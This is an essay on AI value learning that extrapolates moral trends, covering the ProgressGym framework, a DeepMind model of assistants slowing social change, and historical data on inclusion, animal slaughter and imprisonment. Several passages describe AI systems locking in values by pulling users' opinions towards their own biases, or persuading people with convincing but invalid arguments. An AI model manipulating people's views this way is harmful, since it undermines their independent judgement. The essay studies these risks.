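# Extrapolating Moral Trends When History Points in Several Directions

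## The problem of following a moral trend

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research on machines that infer what people care about from evidence, instead of following goals that programmers wrote in advance. Such a machine is called a value learner. Its evidence may be people's choices, their answers to questions, or examples of outcomes that somebody has marked as good or bad. It uses this evidence to rate outcomes that nobody has marked, then takes the action it expects to lead to the best-rated outcome.

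Researchers took up the idea because written goals fail in odd ways. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses an early suggestion to train a recogniser on happy faces and voices, then have a powerful machine bring about whatever the recogniser scores highly. The easiest way to get a high score would be to build huge numbers of tiny mechanical dolls that imitate happiness. A rule against dolls would not fix the problem, because the machine would switch to the next easiest trick. Soares compares the task to spotting a cat in a video. Nobody can write down a good rule for this, but a system can learn one from labelled examples, and perhaps it could learn values in the same indirect way.

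In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people care about far more than their behaviour can show, so any such learner must predict the rest of their values from a small part. He proposes inferring some values from others, on the grounds that human values have a rational structure. There is a further gap between the values people hold today and the values they will hold later.

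### A snapshot or a direction

Most methods for building machines that make moral decisions don't account for change over time. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), the standard method is to ask people for their judgments once and fit a model to the answers. People's opinions at that one time become the machine's fixed target.

The objection to snapshots is that past majorities were wrong about major moral questions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine that Archimedes, the Greek mathematician of the third century BC, had built a long-lasting artificial mind with a fixed copy of the moral code of his time. Ancient Greeks accepted slavery, so the machine would have gone on accepting it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky see no reason to think that the present is the first age without such errors, and they think people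 today may be unable even to recognise some of their own. In their example, a later age might call compulsory schooling child abuse, or it might take the opposite view and say the same of letting children leave school at eighteen.

Archimedes' machine would have caused value lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of one period's values, errors included. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software framework for extrapolating values from historical texts, describes how language models could cause lock-in without being superhuman. The models learn from text and human ratings that carry the biases of the day, then talk to many people and pull their opinions towards those biases. In the experiments that *ProgressGym* cites, individual users' views shifted after they worked with an opinionated model. Extending this to a whole society is an inference, though a plausible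 one.

A trend-following value learner is meant to escape this. It takes evidence about values from several dates, estimates how they have changed, and aims at the values the trend leads to rather than present ones. In the early nineteenth century, such a learner with good records of how opinion on slavery was moving could have aimed at values ahead of the majority's. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not propose such a machine, but their warning against a mind that stays fixed where civilisations "seem to exhibit directional change" provides much of the motive for one. They also note that change for its own sake would not help, since the Greeks could not have improved their ethics by changing them at random.

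In an older proposal for looking past present opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a superintelligent machine should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, were less confused and had longer to think, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, gives the reason for this, that people's current wishes are probably biased, ignorant and inconsistent, but declines to assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky's extrapolation follows a course of reflection that nobody has observed. Soares warns that, in such an extrapolation, a powerful search for arguments that would change people's minds might find some that persuade without being valid, and anyone asked to check them would already have been exposed to them. History looks safer by comparison because the recorded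 changes happened to real people, and no machine searched for the arguments that moved them.

### The expanding circle and two countertrends

The case for following history is easiest to make if history has a direction, and the best-known account of one is the expanding circle thesis, which holds that moral concern has spread to wider groups over time. The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky set it out in his *History of European Morals* (1869). He wrote that benevolent feeling at first embraces only the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. Lecky was answering critics of the idea of an inborn moral sense, who pointed out that decent people had once accepted infanticide, gladiators and slavery. He replied that a moral sense should produce "a unity of tendency" rather than agreement on standards, so each age sets its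 own standard while the direction stays the same.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin gave a similar account and proposed a mechanism. He argued that as small tribes join into larger communities, each person can see by simple reasoning that he should extend sympathy to all members of his nation, including those he has never met. After that, Darwin thought, only an artificial barrier keeps his sympathy from reaching all nations and races. The modern form of the thesis comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, an essay written for the effective altruism community, credits Singer's book with the concept of a moral circle, the set of beings that a person or society gives moral consideration.

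The same essay lists reasons for doubt. Concern for some groups may have shrunk. The dead are the clearest case, since many societies once gave their ancestors far more regard than people now do. Foreigners, animals and future generations can't be ranked on a single scale of distance, so it is unclear in which direction the circle is supposed to grow. Concern for one group may do little for another. And the circle need not keep growing just because it has grown so far. Lecky himself wrote that in moral change "we always lose something". He thought that civilisation encouraged gentleness and industry but somewhat weakened reverence and self-sacrifice.

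Two historical trends seem to contradict the thesis. The number of animals that people kill for food each year has multiplied. The United States' imprisonment rate rose about fivefold before it began to fall.

A defender of the thesis can reply to the first of these countertrends that the rise in slaughter may reflect new capabilities and greater wealth rather than a loss of concern. Earlier generations enjoyed bear-baiting, and they would presumably have built factory farms too if they had known how. This reply may well be right, but it is an argument about how to interpret the numbers, and a learner that only extrapolates them cannot use it unless its designer builds it in.

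### Caged hens in 2100

Suppose a trend-following value learner helps plan egg production and has to judge its plans by the values of 2100. Should it treat caging laying hens as acceptable? The question would be hard even for a snapshot learner today, since many shoppers say they dislike cages but still buy eggs from caged hens. A trend-following learner must also predict how values will change by 2100.

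If the designer gives the learner a measure of concern for animals, such as the spread of laws against cruelty, and that measure rises, the learner will extend the trend and predict that people in 2100 will reject keeping hens in cages. If the designer instead gives it the number of animals killed, and that number rises, the learner will infer that people put a high and growing value on cheap animal food, and will plan for cages. The number killed is weak evidence for cages, though, because a society could kill many hens without caging any.

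The imprisonment series covers only people who have broken the law, so applying it to hens requires another premise. A designer might treat it as a sign of how readily a society accepts confinement in general. The long rise in imprisonment would then support caging hens, while the recent fall would count against it. The learner's view of hens in 2100 would depend on how much of each trend was in its data.

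### Noise and underdetermination

Better data would correct one kind of error, but they wouldn't settle the whole matter. Keswani and colleagues asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons, twice each. People changed their answer to the same comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when some considerations favoured each patient. Some of this variation is noise, caused by things unrelated to the person's values, such as fatigue or a lapse of attention. The noise averages out if people are asked often enough.

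Some of the variation in participants' answers was probably not noise. Models fitted to one person's answers agreed less the further apart the sessions were, and some participants seem to have settled on a simpler way of deciding that used fewer factors. Keswani and colleagues leave open whether a machine should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither when people change in this way, and they doubt that anyone can tell why people changed from records of their choices alone. Two weeks of questions about kidneys differ greatly from a century of moral history, but the historical record surely also mixes noise with real change, and nobody can go back and question the people whose views it preserves.

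Underdetermination is a separate problem from noise, and removing the noise would not solve it. Evidence underdetermines a question when it fits two or more hypotheses that disagree about cases nobody has observed. Soares retells a well-known parable about a program that learned to tell photographs of woods with a hidden tank from photographs of empty woods. The program did extremely well, even on pictures its makers had held back for testing, but then failed on new ones. The makers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, and the program had learned to measure brightness. "There is a tank" and "the picture is dark" fitted every photograph equally well, and sharper photographs from the same two days would still have fitted both.

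Trends have the same weakness. Consider an invented index of concern for animals that stood at 10 in 1900, 20 in 1950 and 30 in 2000, and let *t* be the number of half-centuries since 1900. The rule 10 + 10*t* fits all three values and gives 50 for 2100. The rule 10 + 10*t* − *t*(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2) also fits them, because its last term is zero at each of the three dates, but it gives 26 for 2100. Concern keeps rising under the first rule, but under the second it peaks and then falls below its level in 2000. Measuring the three values more precisely would not rule out either rule. A new value for 1975 might rule one of them out, but we could easily write another rule that fits that value too and still bends afterwards.

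The second rule looks contrived, and most people would choose the straight line. Justifying that choice is harder, a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened with his invented colour word "grue". Rivals to the straight line need not be contrived. A steady rise, a rise that levels off and the upward half of a slow wave can look much alike for a hundred years, then diverge just where the learner needs an answer.

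### Forecast and verdict

Even if the learner predicted the values of 2100 correctly, it would know only what people will value, not what is right. An accurate forecaster in Archimedes' Syracuse would have predicted that slavery would continue for the next three centuries, and a machine guided by that forecast would have helped to continue it. Using the forecast as a moral guide requires a further premise, that later values are better, which the trend cannot establish. The premise has some appeal. The essay on moral circles leans toward the view that people who care about other beings will come to understand those beings' interests better, as long as no lock-in stops them, but it does not count on this. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how a machine with no more moral expertise than Archimedes could tell moral progress from "mere moral instability". They think an answer would require people to understand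 the structure of ethics as well as they already understand the structure of chess.

### Four choices for the designer

Even if morality improves over time, a learner can't predict its future direction from that alone. The learner's designer must also choose what to measure, how much weight to give each domain, which years to use and which pattern to continue.

Three imaginary people in the essay on moral circles show why it is hard to choose what to measure. John thinks that animals do not matter in themselves, but he is vegan because he believes that cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to people. Mary thinks that animals do matter but eats them anyway because giving them up is too much effort. A series on attitudes would count Mary as concerned and leave John out, while a series on behaviour would do the reverse. The essay tentatively treats attitudes as the better guide to what future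 decision-makers will do. It also acknowledges that people sometimes adjust their attitudes to fit their habits. If that effect is strong, Mary's behaviour might be a better predictor than her attitudes. The third person, Susan, cares about animals but supports factory farming because she believes that any existence is better than none. In a society of people like her, even a perfect record of rising concern for animals would mislead a learner about whether that society opposed factory farming.

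A domain is an area of moral life with its own series, such as punishment or the treatment of animals, and a domain weight is the number that sets how much the domain counts in a combined trend. If all the weight is on animals, the imprisonment series has no effect on the answer to the hen question, but with equal weights it does. Equal weights are also the designer's choice rather than a neutral setting, and the result depends on how finely the designer has divided moral life into domains.

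The window is the span of years from which the learner estimates the trend. American imprisonment rose and then fell, so a window that ends before the peak contains only the rise, and one that starts after it contains only the decline. Once the measure, weights and window are set, the learner must still choose a pattern for extending the trend. It can hold the latest value constant, continue the latest slope, or let the slope keep changing. In a plan that extends to 2100, this choice can determine whether hens are still kept in cages.

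## How a learning system extrapolates values from history

ProgressGym, built by Qiu and colleagues, appears to be the first fully worked-out system for extrapolating values from historical trends. It trains language models on nine centuries of writing to represent the people of each century. The system asks each model the same moral questions, looks for a pattern in how the answers change from century to century, and extends that pattern. The designers had to make a choice at every step, and some of those choices can reverse the forecast.

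### Nine centuries of text

The texts date from 1221 to 2022 and total about 38 gigabytes. Qiu and colleagues took them from four collections. Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books, supplied 3,130 documents spread over the whole period. Early English Books Online supplied 60,221, the oldest from 1473. The Pile of Law, a collection of legal and administrative documents, supplied about 1.75 million from 1710 onwards, and the Internet Archive supplied 13,319 from 1770 onwards.

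The mix of sources changes a great deal over time. Everything before 1473 comes from Project Gutenberg, while the Pile of Law, which starts in 1710, makes up more than two thirds of all the text if we multiply the number of documents by their average length. A difference between the fifteenth century and the nineteenth may therefore reflect a change in the kind of document that survives, as well as any change in values. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and the collection's limited cultural diversity. English accounts for 99.94 per cent of the documents, so the collection mostly covers the history of English-speaking countries.

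Old texts also need cleaning. The team filtered out descriptions of the documents and sentences made up largely of symbols. They then used Mistral-7B, a small language model, to correct scanning errors, remove editors' notes and translate older English and foreign languages into modern English. They judged the quality decent, but a model that updates the wording of a medieval text may also make some of its moral views more modern.

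To get a first look at the trends, the team had GPT-4 rate sample passages on five themes, including religion and democracy, then trained a statistical model to estimate ratings for the rest. Ratings for religion peaked in the sixteenth century, the time of the Reformation, and fell steeply after the seventeenth. The estimates varied in accuracy. For religion in the twenty-first century, they were worse than a single constant guess, which is worrying because a forecaster depends heavily on the most recent data. The learner relies on the models of each century rather than on these curves.

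Qiu and colleagues built those models from Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta, in two sizes. They trained a separate copy of each size on each century's texts, which gave 18 models. They then taught every copy to follow instructions by training it on about 3,000 question-and-answer examples chosen to carry no moral opinions. The models' answers differ in plausible ways. For example, when asked how God and the King are related, the thirteenth-century model answers that God is the ultimate ruler and the King is subject to him, while the twenty-first-century model answers that it depends on the culture and religion.

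These models are imperfect substitutes for historical people. Each began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and training on a few gigabytes of old books may not displace much of that. Qiu and colleagues found that the models' worldviews mostly grew less alike as the gap between their centuries widened, but their answers about basic moral concerns stayed similar throughout. They suggest that some parts of morality have been stable, though a shared modern starting point would produce the same result. They concede elsewhere that the models have only a "limited ability" to reflect historical trends in values, and they later trained a second set in the hope of doing better.

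### Nineteen numbers for each century

A language model's values are hidden in billions of parameters, so the team needed some way to measure them. They took 1,868 questions from existing questionnaires and collections of moral dilemmas, and expanded them to 5,104. The answers produce a list of 19 numbers for each model, in four groups:

- Five numbers measure how far the model keeps to basic rules, such as not killing and not depriving people of freedom.
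- Five cover social rules, such as keeping promises and obeying the law.
- Five measure how much weight it gives to concerns such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.
- Four measure its leaning towards a traditional, modern, post-modern or "integrated" worldview.

None of the 19 is about animals or punishment as such. ProgressGym also excludes questions that need knowledge of a particular period, since every century's model has to answer the same ones. A question about battery cages, a twentieth-century invention, would fail this test, although one about shutting hens in a small coop might pass. To find out what ProgressGym implies about caged hens in 2100, a designer would have to train a learner on the forecast answers to timeless questions and then ask it about cages. Its answer would depend partly on how the language model generalises from one kind of question to another,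 which the historical trend would not determine.

A fixed questionnaire has a further limit, which Qiu and colleagues call foundational. Extrapolation can strengthen or weaken moral ideas already in the data, but it is much less clear how it could introduce new ones. They think new concepts have been a primary force in moral progress. If so, a learner that extrapolates from a fixed questionnaire may miss the most important changes.

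### Following, predicting and co-evolving

ProgressGym tests learners by moving them through history one century at a time. In each round, the learner asks the current century's model questions, records which answer in each pair that model prefers, and updates its own values. The framework then scores the learner on one of three tasks.

The first task, PG-Follow, tests whether the learner keeps up with the present. Each round's score is the cosine similarity between the learner's 19 numbers and those of the current century's model. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge. The round scores add up to a maximum of 8.

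PG-Predict gives the learner the same information but also compares the learner with later centuries. Qiu and colleagues argue that following the present closely is not enough to prevent lock-in, because it still tends to reinforce the status quo.

The third task, PG-Coevolve, adds the learner's influence on people. In each round, a simulated human learns first from the next century's answers, which represent the influence of history, and then from the learner's answers. The score depends on how close the simulated human's values come to those of later centuries. A learner that keeps people from moving toward those later values should score badly, even if it describes their present values perfectly.

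### The difference rule

Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of methods. "Lifelong" methods train the learner on each century's preferences in turn. "Extrapolative" methods forecast the preferences of a later century and train the learner on the forecast.

The forecast relies on backward differences. The first backward difference of a series is the latest value minus the one before it. The second is the latest first difference minus the previous first difference, and so on. The rule sets the *M*-th backward difference of the forecast to zero, where *M* is the extrapolation order.

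Suppose the question is whether a farmer may keep hens shut in a small coop. A score is positive if people prefer the answer "yes" and negative if they prefer "no", and its size shows how strong the preference is. Suppose the scores for three past centuries, invented for this example, are *x*₁ = 0.2, *x*₂ = 0.6 and *x*₃ = 0.5. We want to predict the next century's score, *x*₄.

- If *M* = 1, the rule is *x*₄ − *x*₃ = 0, so *x*₄ = 0.5.
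- If *M* = 2, the rule is *x*₄ − 2*x*₃ + *x*₂ = 0, so *x*₄ = 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.
- If *M* = 3, the rule is *x*₄ − 3*x*₃ + 3*x*₂ − *x*₁ = 0, so *x*₄ = 1.5 − 1.8 + 0.2 = −0.1.

The first two settings forecast that people will still accept the coop, while the third forecasts that they will reject it. All the settings start from the same three scores, but the first uses only the last score, the second uses the last two, and the third uses all of them. The gap between the forecasts widens quickly if the learner extrapolates one century further.

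| Pattern that the learner continues | *M* in the printed rule | Order in Appendix H | Next century | Century after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Last slope | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Last change of slope | 3 | 2 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

The table has two columns for the order because the paper numbers it in two ways. Under the printed rule, *M* = 1 only repeats the last value. Under a theorem in Appendix H, the prediction comes from a polynomial of order *M* through the last *M* + 1 observations, so *M* = 1 gives a straight line through two points. The theorem's proof equates the two by mistake. It relies on a polynomial of order *M* having an *M*-th difference of zero, which is true only of lower orders. The first difference of a sloping line, for example, is its slope, which is not zero. A footnote gives the lifelong method order zero, which agrees with the theorem.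 "First-order" in the results therefore probably means a straight line and "second-order" a curve, though this conflicts with the printed rule.

The numbering matters in practice because ProgressGym records each century's preference on a question only as +1 or −1. In an invented question about slavery, −1 means accepting it and +1 means rejecting it. Suppose three successive centuries score −1, +1 and +1. A straight line through the last two values forecasts +1 for every later century. A curve through all three forecasts −1 for the next century and −5 for the one after, because it extends the slowdown in change into a reversal. A learner that used the curve to look two centuries ahead would learn to strongly accept slavery, even though people had rejected it for the last two centuries.

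The system gives strong forecasts more influence by copying the relevant pair of answers into the training data up to five times. Appendix H shows that, if we ignore this limit and correct the numbering, training on extrapolated answers is equivalent to extrapolating the training objective itself. For a straight line one century ahead, the new objective is twice the current century's objective minus the previous century's, so training pushes the learner towards present answers and away from past ones.

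### What the tests found

The team combined these methods with two standard ways of training a language model on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate scoring model. For the first two tasks, Qiu and colleagues also compared learners that built on the previous century's training with learners that started afresh each time, and the table below gives the better of the two scores.

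| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Co-evolve, RLHF | Co-evolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 4.275 | 7.034 | 23.251 | 31.683 | 38.645 | 36.650 |
| First-order, one century ahead | 6.238 | 6.947 | 27.156 | 31.328 | failed | 36.538 |
| Second-order, two centuries ahead | 6.753 | 6.678 | 29.489 | 30.073 | failed | 38.959 |

The lifelong and second-order methods lead three columns each, and first-order extrapolation leads none. Qiu and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a straight line is the obvious way to continue a trend, and they take it as a hint that moral progress is more complicated than that. First-order extrapolation still came second in six of the nine comparisons that all three methods completed, counting both ways of starting the training, and last in the other three.

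With DPO, the lifelong method scored highest at predicting, ahead of both methods that make forecasts. This is weak evidence that extrapolation adds little, but the scores also partly measure how well the models withstood repeated training. Repeated training damaged some models so badly that they could no longer follow instructions, and a round without usable answers scored zero. Both extrapolative methods failed in this way on the co-evolving task with RLHF, so the lifelong method won that comparison by default. Qiu and colleagues suggest that greater stability explains why second-order extrapolation beat the lifelong method at following with RLHF, a task that requires no prediction.

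The doubt about numbering makes the table harder to interpret. If the code applies the rule as printed, first-order extrapolation repeats the last value, which the lifelong method also uses, so any difference between their scores would be noise. On the prediction task with RLHF and a fresh start each century, the two scored 27.156 and 16.841, a larger gap than most of those the paper tries to explain.

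The experiment also can't separate the effect of extrapolation order from the effect of distance, because the first-order method looked one century ahead and the second-order method looked two. The best result at following, an average similarity of about 0.88 per round, is less impressive than it seems. None of the 19 numbers can be negative, so even models with rather different values will get a fairly high similarity. Qiu and colleagues call their results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive" and offer them as a source of hypotheses.

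### One history

Repeating the experiments would reduce the noise but would not add historical data. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the real data contain only one trajectory, the course of human history. A learner that needed many examples of moral change would have to train on realistic synthetic histories. But whoever wrote the program to generate them would need a theory of how values change, and the learner would pick up the patterns that theory implies.

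Nine centuries give only eight steps from one century to the next, and the century is only a convenient unit. *Quickstart*, a user guide from PKU-Alignment, the group behind ProgressGym, shows that the framework files each century's texts by year. A designer could therefore use shorter steps, which might reveal a different trend. The designer also chooses the similarity measure, which gives the 19 dimensions implicit weights that nobody set on moral grounds.

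### Is the method neutral about direction?

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, "without *a priori* assumptions on the direction of moral progress". We can test this claim using the formula for the prediction score.

In each round the formula compares the learner with every century. For each century in turn, it takes the learner's highest similarity to that century or any later one, and it adds up the results. Imagine a history of three centuries and a learner whose similarity to them is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, from earliest to latest. The three highest values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 2.0. A second learner has the same similarities in reverse order, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Its closeness to the last century counts three times, so it scores 2.7. (The paper states a maximum of 45 for its own nine centuries, which is less than the printed formula would allow,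 so the code may count fewer terms.)

The claim of neutrality is partly right, because the formula contains no list of good values and would have rewarded the opposite values if history had run in the opposite order. But the paper calls the score a "measure of progress", which assumes that later values are better. The formula doesn't distinguish progress from other change, so it would have rewarded Archimedes' machine for accepting slavery.

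The questionnaire may contain a further assumption. In Appendix E, each number in a model's list measures how likely the model is to give the "progressively-inclined" answer. This doesn't directly reward progressive answers, since the score depends on similarity to other models. But somebody had to decide which answers were progressive before measuring any trend, and swapping the labels on some questions could change the scores because of how cosine similarity works.

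A designer who rejects these assumptions can replace them. ProgressGym scores learners with a component called a judge, and PKU-Alignment's *Quickstart* for new experiments explains how users can write their own. One judge might reward closeness to whichever century showed the most concern about harm. The same learners, given the same historical texts, could then rank in a different order.

### A later model with the direction built in

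ProgressGym's offshoots were at an early stage when one of its developers described them in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support research. Other researchers have since studied changing values without trying to infer a trend from historical texts. In the most detailed example, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a mathematical model from Google DeepMind to study how personal AI assistants might slow moral and social change.

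In their model, each person in a population has an assistant. Each person's values are represented as a point in a space of many dimensions, and the assistant's estimate of those values is a second point. A third point, the normative environment, represents the values that would serve people best under current conditions. "Best" here refers to practical success in dealing with others, and Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that these values are morally right. As the environment moves, people learn from experience and follow it. The assistant updates its estimate from a running average of the person's past values, and its influence pulls the person back towards that average.

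To work out the consequences, Tomašev and colleagues assume that the environment moves at a constant velocity, **v**. It covers the same distance in the same direction at every step. Let *α* be the strength of the assistant's influence, *λ* the speed at which it updates its estimate, and *w* the speed at which the person learns from the environment. For one person and one assistant, the person's values eventually trail the environment by

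(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*) × **v**.

With the simulations' default settings (*α* = *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the person trails by the distance the environment covers in 40 steps. Without the assistant's influence (*α* = 0), the lag would be 20 steps. Raising *α* always lengthens the lag, but an assistant that learns faster lengthens it less. This is a clear account of how an assistant that learns only from the past could contribute to lock-in, though the size of the effect depends on settings that are not estimated from data.

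In the Google DeepMind model, the direction in which values are heading is an assumption, set by **v**, and the analysis concerns only how far people fall behind. ProgressGym at least tries to infer a direction from the historical record, however noisily. Two readers could use the same Google DeepMind equations, with **v** pointing in opposite directions, if one thought society was moving towards accepting caged hens and the other thought it was moving towards banning them.

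This remains true when Tomašev and colleagues let people's values influence the environment. Institutions then adapt to what people on average believe, so assistants that slow changes in people's values also slow changes in institutions. Suppose institutions adapt at a rate of 0.05, the same rate at which people learn. With the other default settings, the environment would move at a third of its original speed, compared with half if the assistants had no influence. In this equation, the assistants can slow the movement but can't change its direction. A real assistant might change the direction if it persuaded many people that animals don't matter.

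As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which the assistant reduces its influence when the person's values are far from the environment's. In the simulation, this helps people recover from a sudden shift. Outside a simulation, an assistant would need to know which values the environment currently favours to measure that distance. For a disputed moral question, identifying those values is close to the problem a trend-following learner was supposed to solve.

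In the simulations, the environment moves in small random steps rather than at constant velocity, with sudden large shifts in some experiments. Stronger influence from the assistant still leaves people further behind, so that finding does not depend on steady movement. The change does matter for a learner that extrapolates. Continuing the last slope gives a perfect forecast at constant velocity, but when each step is random, the last slope doesn't help predict the next one, and the best forecast is the current value.

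## Three historical records and what they measure

Whether moral history drifts steadily or moves in random steps is partly a factual question, and three long records bear on it: the laws and opinions that brought excluded people into equal standing, the number of animals people kill for food, and the US imprisonment rate. Each record looks different under different measures, and in several cases even the direction of the trend changes.

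### The figures

Inclusion is the hardest of the three to quantify, because its record consists mostly of single events. The British Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, Brazil in 1888 and Mauritania in 1981. Women gained the vote in New Zealand in 1893, across the United States in 1920 and in Swiss national elections in 1971. England and Wales decriminalized private sex between adult men in 1967, and India's Supreme Court ended a similar ban in 2018.

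A learner needs a quantity, so its designer might count the places that have changed their laws. Until 1961 every American state banned sex between men. Thirteen still did in 2003, when the US Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans. Opinion polls provide a smoother series. The polling company Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did by 2021.

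The usual source for animals is the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations agency whose slaughter figures start in 1961. For prisons, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Federal and State Prisoners by Jurisdiction and Sex* (2003) lists a U.S. imprisonment rate for every year from 1925 to 2001, and *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025) extends the official series to the end of 2023. *World Prison Population List* (Fair and Walmsley, 2024) uses a broader count that includes people awaiting trial.

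| Record | 1925 | About 1960 | About 2000 | Latest figure here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states that ban sex between men | all 48 | all 50 | 13 (early 2003) | no enforceable bans |
| Americans who approve of Black–white marriage | – | 4% (1958) | 64% (1997) | 94% (2021) |
| Land animals killed for meat each year, worldwide | – | about 8 billion (1961) | about 45 billion | over 80 billion (2022) |
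| US prisoners with sentences over one year, per 100,000 residents | 79 | 119 (1961) | 470 | 360 (2023) |
| US prisoners including those awaiting trial, per 100,000 residents | – | – | 683 | 531 (2021) |

### Law and practice

The legal record overstates inclusion wherever practice lags behind the law. Women won the vote throughout the United States in 1920, but Southern states kept most Black women and men from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. No country now allows one person to own another, so a record of abolition laws would show abolition as complete. Yet the International Labour Organization and two partner bodies estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021.

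The inclusion record also overlaps with the prison record. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States except as punishment for crime. Every state except Maine and Vermont bars people from voting while they are in prison for felonies. The rise in imprisonment therefore deprived many Americans of protections that appear as gains in the inclusion record.

Laws and public opinion also don't all move in one direction. In 2023 Uganda introduced the death penalty for some same-sex acts, and acceptance of same-sex relations has recently slipped in US polls. A designer who looks only at a few rich countries up to about 2015 will find a much clearer trend than one who looks at the whole world up to the present.

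### Counting animals

The number of land animals killed each year has risen about tenfold since 1961, partly because the human population grew from about 3 billion in 1961 to about 8 billion in 2022. The number killed per person rose roughly fourfold, from fewer than three a year to about ten.

Much of the rise in animals killed per person comes from a switch to smaller animals. Chickens made up about four fifths of the total in 1961 and make up about nine tenths now. A steer yields more than a hundred times as much meat as a chicken, so a family that replaces beef with chicken causes far more deaths without eating any more meat. The number of cattle slaughtered each year less than doubled between 1961 and 2022, and the number per person fell. World meat production by weight grew roughly fivefold, half as much as the number of animals.

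Including fish would change the total again. The FAO reports fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate their number from the average size of each species. Fish welfare researchers Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate that between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish were caught a year from 2000 to 2019. With colleagues, they estimate that between 78 and 171 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019. In a total that counts every animal equally, wild fish would far outnumber chickens. The wild catch has stayed roughly level by weight since the late 1980s, so a total that includes it has probably grown much more slowly since then than the total for land animals.

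The FAO's series also omits the male chicks killed in egg production, because they never enter the meat supply. Hatcheries kill about 7 billion of them a year, since males of the laying breeds lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Germany banned the practice from 2022, but the slaughter figures don't measure this improvement in its treatment of chicks.

All of these measure conduct. Laws and attitudes have changed differently. Between 2008 and 2015, the share of Americans who told Gallup that animals deserve the same rights as people rose from 25 to 32 per cent. In 2008, California's voters approved a law against keeping hens in cages too small for them to spread their wings. From 2008 to 2015, the number of chickens killed in the United States stayed close to nine billion a year, and the world total kept rising. A designer could describe the period as one of rising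 concern, no change or growing harm, and cite sound data for each description.

### Counting prisoners

The official American imprisonment rate covers people sentenced to more than a year. For almost half a century it stayed within a fairly narrow band. In the Census Bureau's figures, it rose from 79 per 100,000 residents in 1925 to 137 in 1939, fell during the Second World War, and stood at 93 in 1972. It then rose every year until 1999. The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics, which collects the data, puts the peak at 506 in 2007. According to Mueller and Kluckow, the rate fell from 479 in 2013 to 355 in 2022, then rose to 360 in 2023.

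Mueller and Kluckow's yearly prison totals, which include people with shorter sentences, fell by about 323,000 between 2013 and 2023. Nearly two thirds of that drop, about 209,000 people, came in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Sentencing Project's *Mass Incarceration Trends* (2026) notes that numbers rose by 2 per cent in 2022, the first increase in nearly a decade, and by another 2 per cent in 2023. Not all of the decline, then, can be treated as a steady softening of attitudes to punishment.

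Officials have also changed who counts as a prisoner. The *Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics 1996* explains that the figures for 1925 to 1939 include people who had committed only minor offences, while those for 1940 to 1970 cover only adults convicted of serious ones. The one-year threshold dates from 1971. The rate dropped from 137 in 1939 to 131 in 1940, and the new definition may explain some of the drop. In the late 1970s, officials also began to count the prisoners for whom each prison system was legally responsible, instead of those it physically held. For 1977, the Census Bureau gives a rate of 126 under the old method and 129 under the new one. Changes this small matter little beside a fivefold rise, but they could mislead a learner that relies heavily on the difference between two neighbouring years.

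The choice of institution matters more. Most people in American local jails are awaiting trial or serving short sentences, so the imprisonment rate leaves them out. *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng, 2026) reports a jail rate of 194 per 100,000 residents in 2024, down from 234 ten years before. *Correctional Populations in the United States, 2023* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2025) also includes people on probation and parole. It reports that 2,100 of every 100,000 adults were under some form of correctional supervision, a rate unchanged for two years.

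Immigration detention, by contrast, has grown. Davis Vanguard's *Rapid Expansion of Immigration Detention Reshapes US Carceral System* (2026), a news report on research by the Prison Policy Initiative, describes a 58 per cent increase in one year in the number of people held by the federal immigration agency. The increase, about 25,200 people, accounts for nearly all of the recent growth in the total number behind bars. Over the same year, the number held for federal crimes fell by about 10,000. The official imprisonment rate misses the growth in detention because immigration detention is not a criminal sentence. Yet detention may be a better test of the expanding circle thesis than the imprisonment rate, because the thesis holds that concern spreads beyond the nation, and these detainees are foreigners.

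### Prisons around the world

The United States is only one country, and an unusual one. Fair and Walmsley count at least 10.99 million prisoners worldwide and think the true total may exceed 11.5 million, because figures for China are incomplete and those for North Korea, Eritrea and Somalia are missing. IDPC's *Global Prison Trends 2026* (2026) puts the total at 11.7 million.

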